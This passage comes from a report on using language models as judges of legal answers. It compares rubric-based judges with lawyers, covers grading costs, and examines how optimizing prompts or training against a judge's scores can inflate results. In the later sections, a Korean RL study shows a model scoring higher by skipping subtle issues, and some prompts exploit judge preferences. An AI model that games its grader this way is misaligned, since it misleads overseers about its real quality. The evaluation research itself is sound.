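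Even a perfect judge would be expected to correlate at no more than 0.76 with a single law professor of 1968. A correlation of 0.93 requires the reference to have a reliability of at least 0.86 (0.93²), unless chance or shared habits raised the correlation.

Both explanations for the high figure are plausible. A professor who follows a rubric should be more consistent than the 1968 professors, who had none. The rubric also gives GPT-5 the professor's priorities. If the professor gives many points for a minor issue, the model will too, and their agreement will rise even if other professors would weight the issue differently. A law school wants an assistant who helps grade the exam to match the professor in this way, but such agreement is weaker evidence that the model grades as lawyers in general would.

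A professor regraded one of the questions, which allows a small comparison between human graders and GPT-5. The two human gradings were closer to each other than to GPT-5's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 can match a second human grader who uses the same rubric.

The researchers also reviewed the largest disagreements between GPT-5 and the professors, and found errors by both. Some of the disagreement that counts against a model judge therefore comes from the professors' errors, which a judge that matched them perfectly would have repeated. Correlation alone understates how useful a model judge is as a second reader, whose disagreement prompts the professor to look again.

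### Splitting the answer into separate claims

A rubric requires a lawyer to decide in advance what a good answer contains. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this work by splitting up the answer instead. Their team, from the legal AI company Robin AI and Amazon Web Services, interviewed four lawyers about how they review answers to questions about a contract. One lawyer described comparing each sentence of the answer with the relevant section of the contract.

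LeMAJ imitates this. A language model receives the contract, the question and the answer, and divides the answer into "legal data points", each a self-contained piece of information. It marks a point as incorrect if it contains a factual error, irrelevant if it is true but doesn't help answer the question, and correct otherwise. It then adds any important information that the answer left out and marks it as missing.

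In one example, the question is what the payment terms are:

| Legal data point | Mark |
|---|---|
| The terms depend on the schedule in the statement of services. | Correct |
| Invoices are due within 45 days of receipt. | Correct |
| An order form may set different terms. | Irrelevant |
| Late payment may lead to suspension of services, unless the parties dispute the payment. | Missing |

The correctness score is the number of correct points divided by the number of correct and incorrect points, which here is 2/2, or 1. The relevance score also counts the other two marks. Two of the three points in the answer are correct and relevant, and the answer contains two of the three points it should have. The relevance score combines these two shares, both 2/3, so it is also 2/3.

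LeMAJ's correctness scores had a correlation of 0.26 with legal experts' scores on the paper's own contract questions and 0.70 on questions from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks. The baseline was the same language model, given the same materials and a short instruction to "evaluate the correctness of the answer". Its correlations with the experts' scores were only 0.08 and 0.02, respectively.

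Results on the two datasets probably differ so much because of how many errors each contains. In the researchers' own data, lawyers marked only 24 of 2,144 data points as incorrect. When nearly every answer is right, a few disagreements are enough to make the correlation low. The LegalBench set also had too few wrong answers, so the researchers wrote 20 incorrect or partly incorrect ones and added them to the 150 model answers. The 0.70 may mostly reflect LeMAJ's ability to spot errors that people planted, which may be easier to find than a model's own.

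Accuracy is even less informative here. LeMAJ's correctness score fell in the same band as the expert's for 88% of the LegalBench answers. A program that rated every answer fully correct could have matched the expert on as many as 88%, because only 20 of the 170 answers were deliberately wrong.

Splitting answers into data points may also help lawyers agree with one another. Two legal experts gave the same correctness score to 77% of the 150 original LegalBench answers on a five-point scale, and to 88% when they marked data points. Some of that gain may come from the change of scale. On the five-point scale, "completely correct" and "mostly correct" are different scores, while an answer split into data points gets full marks unless someone marks a point as incorrect. Agreement on relevance barely changed, from 53% to 54%. Lawyers can check a statement against a contract, but they have to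 use their own judgment about how much a client needs to know.

Enguehard and colleagues suggest letting answers with high LeMAJ scores skip human review, which they estimate would save up to half of the lawyers' time on their own data. This is risky because a lawyer would never see the answers that LeMAJ passed by mistake. In a review of 212 marking errors, the largest group, 90, came from LeMAJ being too lenient about missing detail.

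The method suits contract questions because the contract contains most of what the judge needs. It would help much less with the oven case, because the judge could report section 2-205 as missing only if it could identify the section as relevant on its own. Nagl notes that splitting an answer also doesn't assign weights to the parts, a weakness it shares with checking a summary fact by fact.

### Checking one criterion at a time

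A lawyer writes a task rubric for a particular question, so it can include section 2-205. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of such rubrics in American law. Practicing attorneys with an average of 15 years' experience wrote 413 research questions, each with a solution and about nine yes-or-no criteria. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion and its cited sources pass verification.

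To choose a model judge, the researchers had three attorneys and three models check 341 criteria on 45 answers to 15 of the questions. The table compares each model with the majority of the attorneys.

| Judge | Agreement with the majority | Kappa | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 0.72 | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 0.73 | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 0.71 | 3.2% | 10.3% |

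The attorneys agreed with one another on 83.4% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.64. The models seem to do better than the attorneys, but they were compared with the majority vote of three attorneys. A majority is easier to match than a single attorney, because the other two usually outvote one attorney's mistake.

The size of this effect depends on why the attorneys disagreed. Suppose each criterion has a right answer and each attorney independently gets it wrong with probability *e*. Two attorneys agree when both are right or both are wrong:

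(1 − e)² + e² = 0.834

This gives *e* = 0.091. The majority of three attorneys is then right 97.6% of the time, and a fourth attorney would match it on 89% of the criteria (0.909 × 0.976 + 0.091 × 0.024). By this estimate, all three models did slightly worse than a fourth attorney would.

At the other extreme, the attorneys might always agree on most criteria and judge the rest at random. A fourth attorney would then match the majority only as often as they would match a single attorney, on 83% of criteria. The models' 87% lies between the two estimates, so the models were probably about as good as a fourth attorney.

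Even this conclusion depends on what the study's 83.4% measures. The table of results describes it as agreement between pairs of attorneys, but the main text describes it as the attorneys' agreement with the majority. If the text is right, the attorneys had an advantage, because each cast one of the three votes that decided the majority. The models would then have done clearly better than a fourth attorney.

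Small error rates can add up when a single failed criterion fails the whole answer. GPT-5.4 wrongly failed about 10% of the criteria that the majority considered met. If those errors were independent, it would fail more than half of all perfect answers with eight criteria. But its verdict on the whole answer matched the attorneys' majority on 86.7% of the 45 answers (kappa = 0.71), so many of its errors probably occurred in the same answers or in answers that failed anyway. The attorneys' figure was 87.9% (kappa = 0.74).

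Under the strict rule, good marks elsewhere cannot make up for a decisive error. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the 13 models tested, earned 85% of the available points on average but got only 43% of the answers fully right. Across all models, answers to 29.5% of the questions missed at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria, which include the central legal conclusion.

Two Chinese benchmarks also use expert rubrics. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a rubric can change a grade. The question was how a divorced couple who still lived together should share a lottery win. A model judge gave one answer 76.5 of 80 points without a rubric, while a judge using the rubric gave it 49. The answer reached the right conclusion but lost 15 of the 20 points for statutes and didn't explain why the couple had divorced on paper. The researchers chose this single example,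 so it doesn't show how much rubrics change grades on average. But it suggests why the Polish answer key had so little effect, since that key, unlike this rubric, didn't give points for each statute and step.

According to Nagl, *PLawBench*'s model judge correlated with the experts' average scores at 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the type of task, while individual experts correlated with that average at 0.84 to 0.88. Such an average normally includes each expert's own scores, which gives the experts an advantage over the model.

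*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 12,337 criteria for 649 questions, and some of the criteria carry negative points. For example, in a question about who gets paid first from the sale of a car, an answer loses points if it wrongly ranks the repair shop's claim below the lender's. A deduction for a doctrinal error can outweigh the credit an answer earned elsewhere, whereas a positive criterion can only withhold credit for the error.

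Three legal experts checked the judge on six models' answers to 50 of the questions. The judge's average kappa with a single expert was 0.59. This is closer to the 0.64 between pairs of American attorneys than to the 0.71 to 0.73 for models against a majority, though the law, the questions and the judge all differed.

The judge's ranking of the six models agreed with the experts' ranking at 0.80 on Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Its agreement with three other model judges was between 0.97 and 0.99, but high agreement was easier to reach in that comparison because it covered 18 models, four of which scored far below the rest. Chen and colleagues also revised or dropped questions on which a small model beat a larger one from the same family or the scores barely differed. This removes some bad rubrics, but it may also remove questions that large models really get wrong.

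### What a rubric leaves open

A rubric can settle some disagreements between lawyers in advance, but only those its writer foresees. A line stating how many points to deduct for not naming Section 1023/1 would probably have prevented the Thai examiners' dispute.

Suppose a rubric for the bakery case gives 4 points for deciding whether the duty to complain applies to the bakery, and 6 for deciding whether seven weeks was reasonable. One candidate makes a defensible argument that the duty doesn't apply, so the second question never arises and the candidate rightly skips it. If the total stays at 10 points, the candidate can get at most 4, but if the judge grades the answer out of 4, a much shorter answer can earn full marks. Nagl, who uses an example with the same point values, concludes that the examiner needs a separate rule for comparing the two paths.

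Another candidate also decides that the duty doesn't apply, but for a plainly wrong reason, and skips the second question too. The German ban on punishing one mistake twice covers the skipped question, though the examiner can decide how heavily to weigh the consequences of the first mistake. If a candidate discusses the second question and makes a new mistake, it counts separately.

A judge that only checks whether each criterion is met can't tell the first two candidates apart, because both skip the same question. To tell them apart, it has to decide whether the argument for skipping the question was defensible, which is the kind of legal judgment a rubric is meant to make unnecessary. Nagl found no study that tested an automatic grader of legal answers with either kind of script. Nagl, who develops rubric judges, still considers rubrics the best basis for grading, partly because they let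 a candidate see and contest the reasons for a grade.

*Legal Research Bench* largely avoids the problem by including only questions with answers objective enough for attorneys to agree on, which would probably exclude the bakery case. It therefore measures agreement between its model judges and the attorneys only on questions with settled answers, and that agreement may not carry over to questions that lawyers dispute.

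Whoever writes the rubric must also decide which errors should fail an answer. Examiners disagree about this, according to Nagl, so a judge that applies the rubric's rule perfectly may still fail an answer that another examiner would pass. A rubric can also miss what makes one answer better than another. This seems to have happened in Yang and colleagues' study, where attorneys recovered the intended order much better by comparing answers in pairs than by using a rubric.

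### Who pays for the rubric?

Each question in *Legal Research Bench* took about four attorney-hours to build, including the solution and review, or about 1,650 hours for the whole set. *PLawBench* would have taken about 2,550 expert hours, at three hours per question. Chen and colleagues paid about $154,000 for reference answers and rubrics for 872 questions, or $177 per question.

Chen and colleagues paid each expert about $1.50 per question to grade six answers with a finished rubric. By their figures, writing the solution and rubric cost more than 100 times as much. Replacing an expert grader with a model judge therefore saves little unless there are many answers to the same question.

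Rubrics therefore make most sense for a large exam or a benchmark that will test many models. A rubric is of little use when a tenant asks a chatbot whether she may withhold rent, because a lawyer would have to work out the law to write it and could then answer her directly.

A language model can draft rubrics more cheaply, but Nagl reports that such rubrics have so far been worse than expert ones. For a set of Korean bar-exam questions, a model wrote the rubrics from expert solutions, and attorneys reviewed 27% of them. The judge's scores correlated with attorneys' scores at about 0.8, and at about 0.7 on hard questions. Without an expert solution, a model with no knowledge of section 2-205 will leave it out of the rubric, and the judge will pass the same wrong answer as before and give an explanation for each criterion.

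## What happens when the judge's score becomes the target?

A model judge that is good enough to compare existing systems can still mislead a developer who uses its scores to choose or train new ones. Every judge disagrees with lawyers on some answers, and the versions of a system that score best tend to be the ones that benefit from those disagreements. Researchers have used model judges' scores to choose or train systems whose legal answers then score higher, but there is almost no evidence on whether lawyers would see the same improvement.

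### Comparing systems and choosing between versions

Suppose a model judge's score for a system is the score lawyers would give it plus a deviation that depends on how the system writes, such as a few extra points for long answers. The first column below describes a benchmark of very different systems. The second describes 100 versions of a prompt that a developer has written for a single system. The answers these versions produce differ in style as much as those of the benchmarked systems, but hardly differ in legal quality.

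| | Different systems | 100 prompts for one system |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of lawyers' scores | 10 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the judge's deviation | 3 | 3 |
| Correlation between judge and lawyers | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Share of a lead that lawyers would confirm | 92% | 10% |

The last row is V / (V + E), the formula for a single grader's reliability, where E is now the variance of the judge's deviations. The formula assumes that these deviations are unrelated to legal quality.

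If the developer keeps the prompt with the highest score, its score will be about 7.9 points above the average, because the best of 100 values from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Lawyers would see an improvement of only 0.8 points, even though most researchers would trust a judge with this one's correlation of 0.96.

Testing the prompt on more questions wouldn't expose the problem, because the extra points come from the style and not from luck with particular questions. A second judge would expose it only if that judge didn't prefer the same style. Training can also do more harm than selection does in this example, because a model may learn to give up legal quality for something that earns more points.

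### Prompts optimized for one judge and tested on another

*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such gains carry over to a second judge. The researchers started from the prompt that tells models how to answer the Swiss exam questions in *LEXam*. A model answered 60 questions, a judge scored and criticized the answers, and the model rewrote the prompt to fix the weaknesses. The researchers used 240 other questions to pick the best version and repeated the process for six rounds. They then tested the final prompts on 2,541 new questions.

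They did this with a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and a strict one, DeepSeek-V3. The table shows how many points out of 100 each model gained over the original prompt.

| Answering model | Optimized for lenient judge, scored by lenient | Optimized for lenient judge, scored by strict | Optimized for strict judge, scored by strict | Optimized for strict judge, scored by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
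| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 7.17 | 3.40 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 3.50 | 2.79 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.92 | 4.72 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 12.06 | 5.97 | 5.77 |

Every prompt also gained points with the judge it wasn't optimized for, although the smallest gain, 1.00, could be due to chance. Prompts optimized for the lenient judge transferred better to the other judge. For three of the four models, they earned more points from the strict judge than the prompts optimized for that judge did. Each figure comes from a single optimization run, so another run might give a different pattern.

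Elganayni and colleagues think the difference comes from the judges' feedback. The lenient judge mostly complained about omissions, which led to general advice on structuring an answer. The strict judge complained about unwanted material, which led to narrow prohibitions, some of them copied from individual exam cases.

One of these narrow prompts, written for Qwen3-235B, warns the model not to stray from "defamation under Art. 303 StGB", the Swiss Criminal Code. Article 303 covers false accusation, and defamation is in Articles 173 and 174. The prompt still raised scores by almost six points with both judges. The mistake probably affected very few of the 2,541 questions, so the gain may still reflect better answers. But it shows that a prompt can contain a legal error and still score best.

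Optimizing against the *LEXam* panel of three judges, where the lowest score counts, achieved much less. Qwen3-32B, the only model tested this way, gained 0.79 points with the panel and 0.99 with the lenient judge, and lost 0.78 with the strict one. All three changes are small enough to be due to chance. Elganayni and colleagues attribute the weak result to conflicting feedback from the judges. A panel may also have fewer shared preferences to exploit, but results from one model aren't enough to establish this.

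No independent lawyers graded the new answers. The researchers reviewed the ten questions with the largest gains and found that weak answers had become more detailed and legally plausible. In one case, the original prompt had kept the model from reaching the right answer by restricting its choice of law. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, but these ten questions were the most likely to show it.

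All the improved answers in this review were also longer. If both judges favor length, a gain from length with one judge will carry over to the other. Neither judge is a strong substitute for a lawyer, since each failed the alternative annotator test on its own.

Even if the gains are real, they complicate benchmark rankings. With the original prompt, the strict judge scored Qwen3-235B about six points below gpt-oss-120b. With the best prompt for each, the two scored about the same. A benchmark that uses one prompt for every model partly measures how well that prompt suits each one.

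### Rubrics taken from court judgments

Training a model on a judge's scores requires rubrics for thousands of questions, far more than lawyers can write at $177 per rubric. For *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) had a language model extract rubrics from 24,406 judgments of Korean district courts. They chose civil and administrative cases in which the law determines the outcome and left out those that depend on a court's discretion, such as claims for pain and suffering.

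Each rubric is a tree of legal issues. In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sued for payment after a death. The tree starts with their claim and the court's order dismissing it. The next level is whether the death was an insured accident, and below that are the conditions for one, such as an external cause. Each issue includes what a party argued and what the court decided.

The model being tested is given only the facts and the claim, and must predict the order and explain it. A correct order earns 5 of 10 points. The answer can earn up to 2 more points in total for mentioning the issues below the top level, and up to 3 more for resolving them as the court did. An argument that the court never discussed earns nothing, even if a lawyer would consider it good.

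Seven licensed Korean lawyers checked this method on 44 answers with 300 issues. They worked in two groups, and each group marked whether an answer covered an issue and reached the court's conclusion. The two groups agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. Agreement between the lawyers and the commercial models from OpenAI and Google was only 0.62 to 0.74, so here the model judges were not as good as another lawyer. Half of the points depend on the final order, so agreement on the individual issues may be lower than these figures.

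Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model judge that Lee and colleagues examined most closely, was too lenient. It gave credit for legal concepts that were similar to, but different from, the court's, and rarely made the opposite mistake. Yet its prompt set "very strict standards" for legal terms, while the lawyers' guide set a generous standard for whether an answer mentioned an issue. Training a model on such a judge's scores would do little to teach it the difference between similar concepts.

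Lee and colleagues then used the rubrics for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to write answers like those that scored well. They trained a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, with a larger version of Gemma as the judge, and took off points when answers repeated phrases or switched languages. After training, the model's average score on new cases rose from 4.02 to 4.77, close to the 4.82 of the much larger Gemma 3 27B.

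The trained model predicted more orders correctly and resolved more issues correctly, but it mentioned fewer issues. In an invented case with five issues below the top, mentioning an issue earns 0.4 points and resolving it correctly earns another 0.6, so a model can score higher while mentioning fewer issues if it resolves more of them correctly.

| Answer | Issues mentioned | Issues resolved correctly | Final order | Score |
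|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | wrong | 3.2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | right | 7.0 |

Answer B loses only 1.2 points for coverage by leaving out three issues. If discussing them would have led the model to the wrong order, it scores better by leaving them out. Lee and colleagues suggest that training led the model to keep to straightforward issues and avoid subtle ones. A lawyer preparing for trial may need to know about the subtle issues because the other side could raise them.

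The loss is visible only because the score has a separate component for coverage. A single overall grade would have shown only an improvement.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was not the judge used in training, graded the final test, so the higher score is not just a quirk of the training judge. But Gemma and Gemini both come from Google and may share preferences. The part of the gain that comes from predicting the final order is more convincing, because the judge only has to compare the prediction with what the court ordered. Lee and colleagues ran the training once, and no lawyers graded the trained model's answers.

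None of these studies shows a gain in a model judge's score that disappeared when lawyers graded the same legal outputs. Neither the prompt study nor the Korean study could have shown this, because neither had independent lawyers grade the answers before and after optimization. Cost doesn't justify leaving out this step. The seven Korean lawyers worked a total of 12.78 hours at about $187 an hour, so having two groups check all 300 issues cost about $2,400.

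### What published benchmarks disclose about their graders

Developers also use benchmark scores to choose between models, and buyers may rely on them too. Some benchmarks, such as *Legal Research Bench*, publish a careful comparison of their model judge with lawyers, while others publish much less.

In *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs*, Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira (2025) used OpenAI's o1 as the judge for a benchmark based on the written part of the Brazilian bar exam. They checked it on three scripts that successful candidates had shared on a preparatory course's website. The exam's pass mark is 6 out of 10.

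| Exam | Examiners' score | o1's score |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | 10.00 | 9.80 |
| Labor law | 8.15 | 8.15 |
| Civil law | 6.10 | 7.50 |

The perfect match in labor law is partly luck, because o1 gave 0.6 points too few on one question and made up for it elsewhere. More importantly, all three candidates had passed, so the check can't show whether o1 would fail a bad script. It was most generous to the weakest of the three. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed all 21 exams in the benchmark, but it would have failed five exams if o1 overrated its answers by the same 1.4 points. The researchers acknowledge that they had no failing scripts and call for a larger study with official examiners.

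*Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same company, Maritaca AI, cites this result as a strong correlation with human experts but has no human check of its own. It gave 23 models 74 questions from exams for Brazilian judges, and four model judges scored the answers with the official rubrics. The four ranked the models almost identically, with a Kendall's W of 0.984, where 1 means perfect agreement. But the models' average scores ranged from 1.82 to 6.97, and graders can easily agree on the order of systems that far apart. The researchers warn that agreement between the judges doesn't show that their scores are correct, and that the judges may reward formality or miss subtle doctrinal errors.

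They also gave GPT-5.2 the rubrics and had it answer the questions. These answers averaged 9.957 out of 10, which the researchers take as evidence that the judges recognize excellent work. The result also shows how far a model can raise its score by writing to the rubric. The answers may well be excellent if the rubric covers everything that matters, but no human examiner graded them, so it is unknown whether one would also give them nearly full marks.

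Harvey, the legal AI company, discloses even less about its graders. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) reports that Harvey's own models complete 74% of a "lawyer-quality work product", more than the competing models it tested. Harvey's lawyers wrote the rubrics, but the announcement doesn't include who or what applied them, or any figures on agreement with lawyers. The closest outside check is the study by Yang and colleagues, which used tasks from this benchmark and found little agreement between GPT-5.4 and attorneys when both graded with rubrics. That study compared answers from a single model, so it doesn't show that Harvey's ranking of different models is wrong.

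Harvey's newer benchmark is explicitly a training target as well as a test. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes more than 1,200 tasks in which a model works through a client's files and produces a document such as a memo. The benchmark has over 75,000 pass-or-fail criteria for grading these documents. A model judge can apply them, and developers can use each one as a reward in training. A task counts as complete only if it meets every criterion, so skipping difficult issues doesn't help the way it did in the Korean study. But rewarding each criterion separately removes that protection. The announcement reports no comparison between a model judge and lawyers.

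Vals AI, a benchmarking company, runs the test on tasks that Harvey has kept private. This stops a model from memorizing the answers, but a model can still gain an advantage by matching the judge's preferences, because the same preferences apply to new tasks. Artificial Analysis runs its own version with different instructions for the judge, and Vals AI warns that the two sets of results aren't comparable.

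Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools, uses Harvey's newer benchmark to report progress in training. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company further trained an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, with a focus on law, tax and journalism. The model's score on the benchmark rose from 70.6% to 85.7%. The researchers used language models as judges during development and aimed to match their automated tests to human judgments as closely as possible. Even a judge that agrees with experts before training needs another check afterward, because the trained model may write answers unlike any in the sample used for the first check. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experienced attorneys reviewed the work of CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, on 50 complex tasks.

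Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) also used only human graders. It compared four AI products with lawyers working without generative AI on 200 American legal research questions. The products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who had written it, so a model judge's bias can't explain why the products scored higher.

The sample of products is less reliable. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider points out in *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* (2025) that all the market leaders are missing. If vendors tend to withdraw when they expect a bad result, the published scores will make AI products look better than they are.

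The graders also worked from reference answers supplied by law firms. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers lost points because they wrote shorter answers that left out some expected elements, even when those answers were correct. A client might prefer the short answer, but suitability for clients and colleagues counted for only 10% of the score. A developer optimizing a product for these grades would therefore have a reason to make its answers longer, even though people did the grading.
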